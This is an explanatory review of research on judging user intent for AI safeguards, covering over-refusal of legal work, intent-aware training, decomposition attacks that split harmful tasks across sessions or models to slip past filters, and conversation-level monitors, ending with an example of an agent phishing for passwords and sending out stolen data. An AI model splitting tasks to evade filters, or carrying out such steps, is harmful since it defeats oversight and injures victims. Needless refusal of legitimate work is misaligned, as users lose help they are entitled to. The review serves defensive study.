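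The effect does appear elsewhere, however. Courts and law firms sometimes run small models on their own computers to keep case files confidential. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on extracting key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8 percent of the English versions, and 69.0 percent when the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none with or without the claim, so this is a fault of particular models and could presumably be trained away.

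A person's intent can change after a model has helped them, so a correct judgment of it can go out of date. Suppose a woman asks for help with a letter giving her access to her father's bank account because she wants to pay his care bills. A month later, she starts keeping some of the money. Her intent was harmless when she asked, and the model was right to help, but the theft depends on that letter. A provider that monitors the whole conversation may detect the change from later messages, but only if she writes something that shows it.

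A user can request a harmless task on harmful text, such as translating a threat. The user may have received the threat and want to know whether to call the police, or may have written it and want the victim to understand it.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine ordinary tasks involving 1,357 harmful texts, which were written by a model without safety training. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51.2 percent of the texts when asked to translate them, 40.0 percent when asked to summarize them, and only 7.1 percent when asked to write new posts on the same topic. Newer models weren't always more cautious. Across all nine tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

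Chu and colleagues count these outputs as failures, noting that a code of ethics for professional translators requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. But the experiment had no real users, so there were no user goals to assess. A moderation classifier labeled each output by its content, and a faithful translation of a threat is threatening no matter who asked for it. The 51.2 percent therefore measures how often models pass harmful content along, not how often they would help someone with a harmful goal.

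A rule that ignores the user's goal may still be right for weapon instructions, but for threats and hate speech it would fail victims, court interpreters and journalists.

### The argument from ambiguity

People with different goals often type the same words. A person with a harmful goal can also deliberately write what a legitimate user would write, most easily by leaving out the reason for asking. The wording of one message is therefore limited evidence of intent.

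The value of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which compares how often people with harmful and harmless goals produce it. For a message m:

L(m) = P(m | harmful goal) / P(m | harmless goal)

If people with harmful goals sent the same messages as everyone else, in the same proportions, the ratio would be 1 for every message and the provider would learn nothing about intent from reading them. But imitation works only for requests that legitimate users also make, so it doesn't help someone who needs an answer that hardly any legitimate user would want.

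People also need more than the request to judge whether it is safe. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes CASE-Bench, which pairs each of 450 requests with a safe context and an unsafe one. Twenty-one people judged whether each pairing was safe. The paper sets aside only four of the 45 categories on the grounds that context made little or no difference to the verdict. One of the four was crimes against children, where people judged every request unsafe.

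Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a broad conclusion from this kind of argument, comparing building a model that can't be misused to building a computer that can't be used for bad things (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system around it. The reply is right that the conclusion is too broad, because some requests are much more ambiguous than others, and a model can reasonably refuse one that almost nobody would make for a good reason.

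There are two better objections to the argument itself. The first is that many people who misuse models don't disguise what they are doing. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* found users openly asking for malicious code and for ways around network safeguards. Rescorla (2026) thinks preventing misuse is impractical, but limits that judgment to sophisticated users. A safeguard that stops only careless people may still prevent a lot of harm. But leaving out the reason for a request takes no sophistication, and a user who is refused once will quickly learn to do it. Students, testers and people curious to see what the model does also make open requests.

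The other objection is that detail often reveals purpose. Someone who asks how to read his wife's messages without her noticing has said a good deal about his goal. Four people who checked the OpenSafeIntent prompts confirmed the intended label for essentially all the benign and malicious versions, though a model had written those versions to make the intent clear. Agreement is much lower on difficult messages. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), students labeled prompts that were hard to classify automatically. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

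So one message can sometimes give a harmful goal away. An innocent-looking message reveals much less, because nearly everyone can write one.

### Working out the odds

Even a revealing message has to overcome the low base rate. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a harmful goal. The odds are then 1 to 9,999, and each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

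The table starts with a message that is five times more likely to come from someone with a harmful goal than from someone without one, then adds three more signals, each ten times more likely.

| Evidence so far | Odds of a harmful goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| A message with ratio 5 | 5 to 9,999 | 0.05% |
| One more signal with ratio 10 | 50 to 9,999 | 0.5% |
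| Two more | 500 to 9,999 | 4.8% |
| Three more | 5,000 to 9,999 | 33% |

A message with a ratio of 5 looks suspicious, but only one in 2,000 people who send one intends harm. Even among people who show all four signals, only one in three does.

The same arithmetic applies when users state their profession. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models distrust these claims because attackers often make false ones. If attackers claim a profession three times as often as honest users do, the claim raises the probability of a harmful goal from 0.01 to 0.03 percent, which is no reason to refuse an ordinary request.

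The 33 percent is also too high for most real cases, because signals are rarely independent. Someone who names a hacking tool is also likely to use attackers' vocabulary and ask about a particular security flaw. In a harmless user, all three usually come from working in computer security.

Suppose that 60 percent of users with harmful goals use attackers' vocabulary, compared with 6 percent of harmless users, a ratio of 10. But most of the harmless users who have named a hacking tool are professionals, and perhaps 50 percent of them use that vocabulary. Once the provider has seen the tool's name, the ratio for vocabulary is only 60 to 50, or 1.2. If the ratio for the question about the flaw also drops to 1.2, the combined ratio is 5 × 10 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 72, and the probability of a harmful goal is about 0.7 percent instead of 33 percent.

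Dependence between signals can also strengthen the evidence. A question about a building's alarm and one about when its guard goes home may each mean little alone but more together. Still, a provider that multiplies ratios without measuring how its signals overlap will usually be overconfident, and most of the people it wrongly suspects will be professionals.

A model can help a user without being sure what they want. *FalseReject* (2025) describes training models to separate the safe readings of a request from the unsafe ones, answer the safe reading fully and invite the user to clarify. Uppaal and colleagues found some support for this approach. When models turned a dual-use request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19 percent of their answers were unsafe, compared with 58 percent when they kept to the original request but spoke in generalities, and 52 percent when they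 answered directly. Vagueness seems to be a poor safeguard, perhaps because a general explanation can still reveal where the weak point is. These figures depend on an automated grader, whose harm scores for dual-use answers differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Making models state the intent first

Several groups have tried to improve safety decisions by making a model write down what the user wants before it answers or classifies the request.

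The simplest way to identify a user's intent is to ask a model what it is. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) put an instructed "User Intent Analyzer" in front of GPT-4.1 mini and ran two automated attacks on four sets of harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 77 to 98 percent of requests without the analyzer, depending on the attack and the set, and on 48 to 78 percent with it. The average fell from about 89 to 61 percent, which is no better than the 57 percent achieved by a plain reminder to respond responsibly. A filter that checked the model's answers brought the average down to 30 percent.

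Training works better. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* introduces Intent-FT. The researchers paired 100 disguised harmful requests with the plain requests behind them. They gave each pair to a larger model, which explained how to deduce the plain request from the disguised one and then wrote a safe answer. For each harmful example, they added about five harmless ones (ten for GPT-4.1 mini), also with a stated intent, so that the trained model would not treat inferring intent as a cue to refuse.

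The researchers then tested the trained models on 100 other harmful requests. The table shows how many of these got a fully harmful answer when a second model attacked by repeatedly rewriting the request.

| Model | No added defense | Told to analyze intent | Ordinary safety training | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 32 | 98 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99 | 89 | 100 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98 | 60 | 96 | 40 |

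Intent-FT also had the best or nearly the best result against the other attacks, although one of them still succeeded 49 times out of 100 on Qwen. That attack normally adjusts its wording according to how likely the model is to begin a compliant answer. Because Intent-FT's answers always begin with the intent, the attack had to use a cruder signal, so some of the improvement against it may be due to a weaker attack.

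The effects on harmless requests were mostly good. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of the safe XSTest questions than before, while ordinary safety training substantially increased over-refusal. Scores on three reasoning tests changed by −4.8 to +1.9 percentage points, with the largest loss in Llama.

*Paved with True Intents* applies the idea to classifiers. Ferrao and colleagues picked prompts that a group of classifiers had scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for harm. Six students described the prompts' intents in one sentence each and labeled the prompts safe or harmful, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The researchers trained models on this collection, called AIMS, to copy the students' intents and labels. They also trained models to prefer the students' intents over mistaken ones. In a third method, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasoning, intent and label.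 It received a reward either for a correct label alone or for a correct label with an intent that matched the student's.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over five safety tests, and separately for XSTest. The first five rows all use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Classifier | Average F1 | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.749 | 0.904 |
| Copying intents and labels | 0.792 | 0.908 |
| Preferring correct intents, selected run | 0.812 | 0.884 |
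| Reward for the label | 0.818 | 0.904 |
| Reward for the label and the intent | 0.836 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4, no added training | 0.815 | 0.920 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, best existing classifier | 0.809 | 0.851 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-5.4 after training on 1,275 prompts is a good result. It takes about 25 milliseconds per prompt, which is fast enough for a provider to run on every message. The smaller differences are less certain. When Ferrao and colleagues repeated the preference training with ten different sets of mistaken intents, the average score was 0.795, barely above the 0.792 from copying. The 0.812 in the table comes from a favorable run. The uncertainty ranges for the gain from 0.818 to 0.836 overlap slightly, and because they come from resampling, they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

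### Does the stated intent cause the better decision?

These gains may not come from inferring intent, because training also gives models new labels, more practice with disguised requests, and extra text to write before deciding.

Some evidence does favor a causal role. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* reports an experiment that added intents written by the trained models to attacks that had already succeeded against untrained models. Nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini then failed, as did many of those on Llama, but the effect on Qwen was limited. The untrained models hadn't changed, so the added text must have made the difference. But an attack tuned to one exact prompt might fail after any change to it, and adding neutral text of the same length would have tested that. The weak effect on Qwen suggests that extra text alone isn't enough to stop an attack.

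Ferrao and colleagues came close to a direct test when they prepared their mistaken intents. They gave the classifier the same prompt with a different intent already filled in and asked only for the label, with no randomness in the output. Some of these intents flipped the label. When they compared rewards, both versions of the model had to state an intent, so the additional gain, if it holds up, comes from stating it more accurately.

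Identifying the intent correctly is often not enough for a model to handle a message correctly. Reinforcement learning corrected 71 false alarms on real chat messages. In six of them, the simpler model had already written nearly the same intent and still called the message harmful. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar gap in models that answer requests. They took dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked it, in a fresh exchange, what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often replied that it should limit its answer or refuse.

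A judgment may affect a model's answer only if the model makes the judgment before answering. Chu and colleagues told models to check each of 94 hateful texts for safety before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100 percent to 27.7 percent, and the rates for the other five models tested were below 5 percent. The models' actions matched their own verdicts more than 93 percent of the time. But the instruction to check for safety is also a warning to be careful, so the experiment can't separate the verdict's effect from the warning's.

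In one comparison, Ferrao and colleagues kept the training method and prompts fixed. Replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised the average score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' intents raised it to 0.822, so about half the gain came from better labels. In the Intent-FT experiments, a model trained to state intents only on harmless examples remained easy to attack, so stating intents gave little protection without practice on disguised requests.

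Intent, as these methods use the term, is also narrower than a user's goal. In the Intent-FT examples, it is the plain request behind a disguised one. The AIMS guidelines told the students to describe the output the user wanted, using only the prompt, and not to guess at motives that the text didn't support. That was sensible because they had only the prompt, but it means the models learned to recognize what a message really asks for. This helps against disguises and alarming words, but not with plain requests that people make for both good and bad reasons. About 30 percent of the simpler AIMS model's errors remained after all the more advanced training methods, and dual-use requests were prominent among those errors.

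## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into several requests of the kind people make for both good and bad reasons. Such requests are hard to judge even when a user sends only one.

### What counts as a decomposition attack

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless project to illustrate how these attacks are structured. Someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions share almost no vocabulary, and a reader who saw one couldn't guess the others, but the answers all go into the same robot. A decomposition attack works the same way, except that the provider forbids the finished product.

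Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a definition strict enough to test. A task qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- The service refuses a direct request for the whole task.
- The attacker can't complete the task without the service's help.
- The attacker can divide the task into two or more requests, each of which a filter should allow when it sees that request alone.
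- No single answer is enough to complete the task, but all the answers together are.

Liao and colleagues put the last condition in symbols. The model gives answers a₁ to aₖ to k permitted questions. A composer C, which may be a person or another model, combines them into a result z:

z = C(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

The attack succeeds if z is forbidden, even though none of the separate answers is.

The word "should" in the third condition separates a decomposition attack from a filter's ordinary mistakes. If a filter allows an openly harmful part, a better classifier could catch that part. In a decomposition attack, the filter is right to allow each part because harmless users need the same answers.

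Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that a jailbreak succeeds only when the model produces a forbidden answer, even if the user leads up to it gradually over a long conversation. A good enough filter on the model's output could therefore stop a jailbreak, but a decomposition attack may never produce a forbidden answer for the filter to catch.

### From databases to language models

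Researchers in database security studied the same problem decades before modern chatbots existed. Suppose a company database gives out pay totals but not individual salaries. A user asks for the total pay of a department's 12 employees, which is $640,000, and then for the total of the 11 who aren't managers, which is $510,000. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals the manager's salary, $130,000, even though the database's rules allowed both answers.

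Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo call this inference, which means deriving sensitive data from data that isn't sensitive. Aggregation is the related problem of deriving sensitive data from less sensitive data. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* stresses that the people who do this are authorized users working with legitimate data, so passwords and access rules don't keep them out.

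*Secure Databases* (1979) describes the problem using two sets of facts, those a user must not learn and those the user knows. Each query adds to what the user knows, and security fails as soon as the two sets overlap. The user may also know facts from outside the database, which its administrator can't see. Ashby, Jajodia and Smith later covered both inference and aggregation in *NCSC Technical Report*, which gave database vendors and system designers guidance for the US National Computer Security Center.

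Unlike a database administrator, a company that runs a language model cannot list the facts it needs to protect, because the model can answer questions that nobody anticipated.

Glukhov and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2023, in the paper that also contains their impossibility proofs. They call the technique "mosaic prompts". A forbidden text w consists of permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that says how the pieces fit together:

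w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A user can split a harmful task into pieces and request each one in a separate conversation, so the filter sees neither the other pieces nor how they fit together. The paper's earlier proofs applied to filters that judge meaning, but this problem also affects filters that judge wording. Isaac Asimov described the trick in fiction, where several robots that are forbidden to harm anyone each perform innocent-looking steps that together poison a man.

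Glukhov and colleagues concede that splitting a forbidden text into permitted parts helps only a user who knows how the parts fit together but lacks the parts themselves. For example, any forbidden text can be split into letters, which a useful model has to be able to output, but a user who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text. The number of users the attack can help will vary from one kind of harm to another.

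Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) extended the attack to two models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observe that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a capable model with strong safeguards and the easy part to a weak model that rarely refuses. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so even perfect refusal training wouldn't prevent the misuse.

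In Jones and colleagues' formal version of the attack, the attacker has a set of models. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model, sends it a prompt and reads the output. The attacker wins if an output passes a fixed test of success within a set number of turns. The definition needs a limit on the attacker's own skill, because otherwise someone who could already write the harmful output could ask a model to copy it, and that would count as misuse. Jones and colleagues mostly set this limit by automating the attack, with a human choosing the strategy in advance.

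In one experiment, the attacker had to produce working programs with deliberate security flaws. Llama 2 70B, the weak model, succeeded on 2.0 percent of 300 tasks in a single step and on 3.3 percent when each task was split in two and it did both parts. Claude 3 Opus, the capable model, succeeded on none, but the two models together succeeded on 42.7 percent. Splitting the task hardly helped when one model did both parts, so most of the gain must have come from combining the models. GPT-4 judged the programs, and all the models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

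### Measuring what the answers give away

Most tests of a safeguard count how often the model produces a forbidden answer, so they miss attacks that don't need one. In their 2025 paper, Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much closer the attacker gets to knowing the answer to a forbidden question. They can measure this because their attacker is a small language model, and researchers can read the probability it assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question.

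Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer, and h everything the attacker has gathered from the protected model. The leakage compares the attacker's belief in a* before and after:

leakage = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the attacker now thinks the right answer is. The factor in front of it gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up fairly sure. If one attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.001 to 0.009, both have increased ninefold, but only the first attacker has learned anything usable. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Certainty about a wrong answer counts as no leakage, which suits a provider that only wants to keep people from the right one.

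Glukhov and colleagues tested this on 744 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Safety classifiers had flagged all 744. Splitting the questions leaked more information than a common jailbreak method did and set off the filters less often. It also still worked on a model whose developers had tried to train the hazardous knowledge out of it.

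A provider can use this measure to set a limit on leakage. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps the expected leakage from any single answer to at most ε, whatever the attacker asks, then the expected leakage from k answers is at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. If that term is zero and ε is 0.05, 40 answers could leak up to 2.0 in total, about as much as moving an attacker from 10 to 90 percent confidence. To keep the total at 0.05, the provider would have to lower the limit for each answer to 0.00125.

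Such strict limits also affect harmless users. A second theorem puts a ceiling on how much a harmless user can learn from one answer:

information gained by the user ≤ ε + the smallest value of (R + W)

R is how uncertain the user's question would remain for someone who already knew the answer to a forbidden question. W is how far the model's answer would move an attacker toward conclusions the provider permits. The ceiling uses whichever forbidden question and attacker make R + W smallest.

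R is large for a question about soup, because knowing how to make a poison doesn't help anyone make soup. R is zero for a toxicologist whose question has the same answer as a poisoner's, so the toxicologist can learn little more than ε, a very small amount, unless W is large.

The theorem confirms that a filter that works only from the request and the answer can't withhold dual-use knowledge from attackers and still give it to everyone else. It doesn't provide a way to calculate how much a real answer leaks, which depends on what each attacker already believes. A provider that could tell a toxicologist from a poisoner could set a different leakage limit for each, so the result is an argument for finding out more about the user.

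### Misuse uplift

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) consider WMDP a poor test of safeguards because models rarely refuse its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of them. Attackers have no reason to split a question that a model will already answer, and splitting such questions made the answers less accurate.

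Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same subjects, and each new question had to pass three checks. Several strong models without much safety training had to agree on the answer. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, used as examples of well-protected models, had to refuse the question. Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. The first check left 4,042 questions, the second left 1,227, and the third left 50, all in biology. The paper gives the starting number as 4,800 in one place and describes rounds that add up to 7,500 in another, but either way about 1 percent survived.

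The selection makes the questions suitable for measuring misuse uplift. For a set of tasks T, Brown and colleagues define it as

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_weak is the share of tasks that a weak model completes alone and r_attack is the share it completes with a strong model's help. The weak model, usually Qwen 2.5 7B, stands in for an unskilled person. This is much cheaper than a trial with real novices, although a small language model probably fails in different ways from a person.

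The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions that each method got right. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods, and the last column is for ordinary splitting.

| Strong model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |
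| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 |

Splitting the task worked better than asking directly on every model. A jailbreak worked better still on every model except GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks far better than the others. Splitting was by far the most effective method against GPT-5. If this pattern holds, splitting will matter more as providers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

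The rise from 1.3 to 45.3 percent exaggerates what GPT-5 contributed. The questions appear to have four options each, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. The direct score of 1.3 percent is lower only because refusals count as wrong answers, and an attacker whom GPT-5 refused could still guess. Qwen 2.5 7B reached between 28 and 33 percent when it split the questions and answered the parts itself. Compared with that, GPT-5's help added 12 to 18 percentage points, which is still a real gain but much less than the full 44.

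Fifty questions is also a small sample, and another 50 of the same kind could easily give a score seven points higher or lower. No human expert checked the answers, since Brown and colleagues took agreement among strong models as a sign of correctness. Brown and colleagues do show that the questions measure something relevant. The ranking of ten models on BSD correlated at 0.94 with their general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions.

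The uplift depends heavily on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3 235B, a much stronger open model, answered 73 percent of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Qwen 2.5 72B went from 68 to 78 percent. Brown and colleagues argue that a provider's model can still help an attacker with a strong model by running faster or having better tools, but their experiment doesn't measure that. On 15 cybersecurity questions, the gains were smaller than in biology, partly because the strong models refused fewer of those questions.

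GPT-5 also answered only 48.3 percent of the parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0 percent. Many of the parts were evidently not harmless enough for these models, so this is not quite the pure attack that Sun and colleagues define. Liao and colleagues found far fewer refusals across a broader range of subjects. They used a model to split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions, then put the questions to eight models, which answered about 90 percent of them without any refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 percent, but a partial refusal can still contain useful information.

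They also had four AI judges compare the combined answers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models' answers were often more useful for the harmful goal. To explain this, Liao and colleagues prove that as a model gets better at reproducing the patterns of its training data on permitted questions, the risk from combining its answers approaches the risk already latent in that data. If the data contain scattered pieces of something dangerous, a better model reproduces those pieces more accurately. The theorem doesn't imply that every larger model is riskier. In their experiment, the capable DeepSeek model was comparatively safe because it refused 11 percent of the parts outright.

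### Detecting the parts one at a time

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognize the parts of split requests individually. They treated the parts of BSD questions as harmful and the parts of ordinary WMDP questions as harmless, and gave them to Llama Guard 3 8B, an open content classifier from Meta. They ran the same test on jailbreak prompts from the two sets. Then they trained the classifier on a fifth of the prompts and tested it again. The table gives the AUC.

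| Prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Split requests | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Before training, the classifier did little better than guessing on split requests. After training, it would still rate a random harmless part as more harmful than a random harmful one about a quarter of the time. A provider can't block messages on such weak evidence when nearly all its traffic is harmless.

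These conditions helped the defender because the classifier trained on prompts from the same program that produced the test prompts. But the harmless prompts also concerned hazardous subjects, which made them harder to distinguish from the harmful ones than everyday questions would be. Some of the improvement from training may also be an artifact, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the questions behind the harmful prompts but not those behind the harmless ones, and the classifier might have learned to detect traces of GPT-4.1's style.

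Sun and colleagues designed their data to rule out such clues. They collected harmless requests for the same pieces of code that an attacker needs, and rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attack. The same text is therefore harmful in one trial and harmless in another, so no classifier could do better than guess on those requests from the text alone, however much training it had. Real attackers are probably easier to distinguish, but they can make themselves harder to detect by copying how other users write.

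### Splitting work between agents' tasks

An AI agent uses tools to act, for example by editing files or sending messages. This makes splitting more dangerous in one way, because the agent's actions can add up to the finished result without the user combining any answers. Attackers split their work this way in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces a test of such attacks called DecompBench. It has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. They cover eight categories, including financial crime, data theft and tampering with audit records. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each showing which steps depend on which, and used software to fill in the details. They wanted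 tasks that were clearly harmful as a whole, needed several steps, had harmless-looking parts, and were too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

Seven agents received each task both as a single message and as about six parts sent one after another. The researchers erased the conversation before each new part, so only the agent's changes to the workplace carried over.

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the whole tasks, but they refused at least one part of only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the split tasks. Their rates of full completion rose from at most 2.8 percent to between 42.7 and 68.3 percent. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder 30B, refused only 23.8 percent of the whole tasks, and its completion rate roughly doubled, from 15.7 to 32.0 percent.

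Three content classifiers judged each part on its own and labeled about 97 percent of them harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 nearly always agreed. A task has six parts on average, so if each part had an independent 3 percent chance of being flagged, a filter would still flag at least one part in about one task in six.

DecompBench measures the combined effect of splitting tasks and disguising them, because the program that divided the tasks also disguised some of the parts. Kothamasu and colleagues explain that some steps, such as adding a backdated entry to an audit log, would have been openly suspicious without the disguise. A better classifier might detect this kind of concealment.

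When the agents failed to complete a split task, it was usually from a lack of skill. Refusals accounted for 2.8 to 32.1 percent of the failures, and the rest were mistakes in carrying out the work. GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals attempted every whole task and completed none. An attacker with only that model would therefore have gained a lot from using a better one.

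### Whether message-by-message filtering must fail

A filter that sees only one message has to treat identical messages alike. If harmless users also make every request that a harmful task requires, the filter can stop the attack only by refusing some of those users. Sun and colleagues conclude that classifying the current request more accurately cannot solve the problem, because the attacker differs from other users only in what they do with the answers.

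The reasoning is sound, but stopping an attack may affect fewer harmless users than the argument suggests. The filter only has to block one part that the attacker can't do without. Suppose a task needs answers to three questions, which 10,000, 2,000 and 30 harmless users ask each month. Blocking the rarest question stops the attack and inconveniences 30 people. A provider might accept that to prevent a mass-casualty weapon, though perhaps not to prevent a phishing campaign. The argument is therefore strongest when every indispensable part of a task is something many harmless users ask for.

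Many harmful tasks also seem to include a step that is dangerous in itself. Pramod and colleagues prepared 582 conversations in which a user splits up a harmful task, and a rater found a concretely harmful action in 548 of them. In principle, a filter could stop those attacks at that step. But the conversations are synthetic, and an action that looks harmful to someone who has read the whole conversation may look ordinary in a single message.

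The attacker may also be able to complete the dangerous step elsewhere. If the step is easy, a weak model without safeguards can do it, and it never reaches the provider's filter. This makes the experiment by Jones and colleagues important despite its age. A message filter is reliable only when a step is both recognizably dangerous and too difficult for the attacker to complete without the provider's model. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons target such steps, including the purification of restricted chemicals. Fraud and harassment seldom have such a step, because the harmful part is usually easy.

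Combining the answers takes skill too. Sun and colleagues used a model without refusals to split each of 491 harmful programming tasks into parts. It produced a plan for every task, but only 262 of the plans (53 percent) led to parts that worked and fitted together. Each plan got only one attempt, so an attacker who kept trying would probably do better.

Splitting a harmful task may help most when the attacker is competent enough to assemble the parts but not quite able to produce them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, help from Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate of the weak Llama 2 13B only from 0 to 4.0 percent, while the larger Llama 2 70B gained about 40 points. Mixtral 8x7B, which already managed 25.3 percent alone, gained only 6. Qwen3 235B gained nothing from GPT-5 on the BSD questions. This evidence comes from only a few cases, and the tasks differ.

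As free models improve, more people will be able to combine answers, but those models will also be able to do more of the work without a provider's help. A provider that wants to know how much its filters matter would need to repeat the uplift measurements against the best open models available at the time.

Message-by-message filtering fails against some split tasks, those where each difficult part has many legitimate users and the attacker can put the parts together. In those cases, the evidence the filter needs is outside the message it is judging. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports that a monitor judging each new part together with the earlier ones defended successfully in 93 percent of cases, outperformed Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, and cut costs by 90 percent.

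## Monitoring a whole conversation

A conversation-level monitor can connect requests that look harmless individually if the user sends them in the same conversation. One such monitor may flag text that another does not, because developers must choose how much of the conversation a monitor covers, how often it runs, and what it scores.

### How monitors differ

Monitors range from the simplest, which read only the latest message, to the most thorough, which read the whole conversation so far. Reading more doesn't always help, because the few passages that matter can be easy to miss in a long conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested a two-step compromise. A model first reads the whole conversation and copies out at least five passages that bear on how suspiciously the AI agent is behaving. A second call to the model then scores the agent using only those quotes and the user's first message.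 *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes another way to shorten the material, by giving the monitor summaries of what a model did.

The frequency of judging limits how early a monitor can step in, because it can't flag a message that it never evaluates. It also determines much of the cost. Suppose that a conversation has n messages of equal length. A monitor that judges each message on its own reads n messages in total, but one that rereads the whole conversation every time reads

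1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

For a conversation of 72 messages, that is 2,628 instead of 72. Judging only after the agent's messages saves some of this.

Judging more often also creates more chances for a false alarm, since one flag marks the whole conversation. The harmless conversations that Pramod and colleagues used average about 28 messages. If a monitor judged every message and its errors were independent, it could wrongly flag only about one message in 270 to keep false alarms to at most 10 percent of those conversations.

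Of the choices in designing a monitor, what to score is the most closely related to intent. A goal-judging monitor rates how malicious the user's requests seem taken together. An action-judging monitor may read the same conversation, but it rates what the agent is doing now and uses the earlier messages only as background.

### The harm window

Most tests of a monitor count whether it flags a harmful conversation at all, which gives the same credit to a flag on the opening message and one that comes after the stolen files have gone. In their benchmark of October 2026, Pramod and colleagues also measure when the first flag comes. They mark three points in each harmful conversation:

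- E, the message in which the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself
- O, the message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal
- X, the tool call that carries out that goal

The harm window runs from E to X, and a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside it. A first flag before E counts as early, and one after X counts as late.

One of their examples has 72 messages. The user wants to steal a company's financial data and splits the work into ordinary-looking requests, with unrelated harmless ones in between.

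| Message | What happens | A first flag here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent says it will look up public information about the company | Early |
| 14 | It drafts an email meant to trick employees into giving up their passwords | Early |
| 24 | The user asks it to send the email | Early |
| 25 | The agent commits to sending it (E) | In the window |
| 32 | The emails go out | In the window |
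| 41–44 | The agent collects the replies, which contain passwords | In the window |
| 51 | It logs in to the company's staff portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | It announces that it will send the findings to the attacker (O) | In the window |
| 68 | It makes the tool call that sends them (X) | In the window |
| 71 | It reports success | Late |

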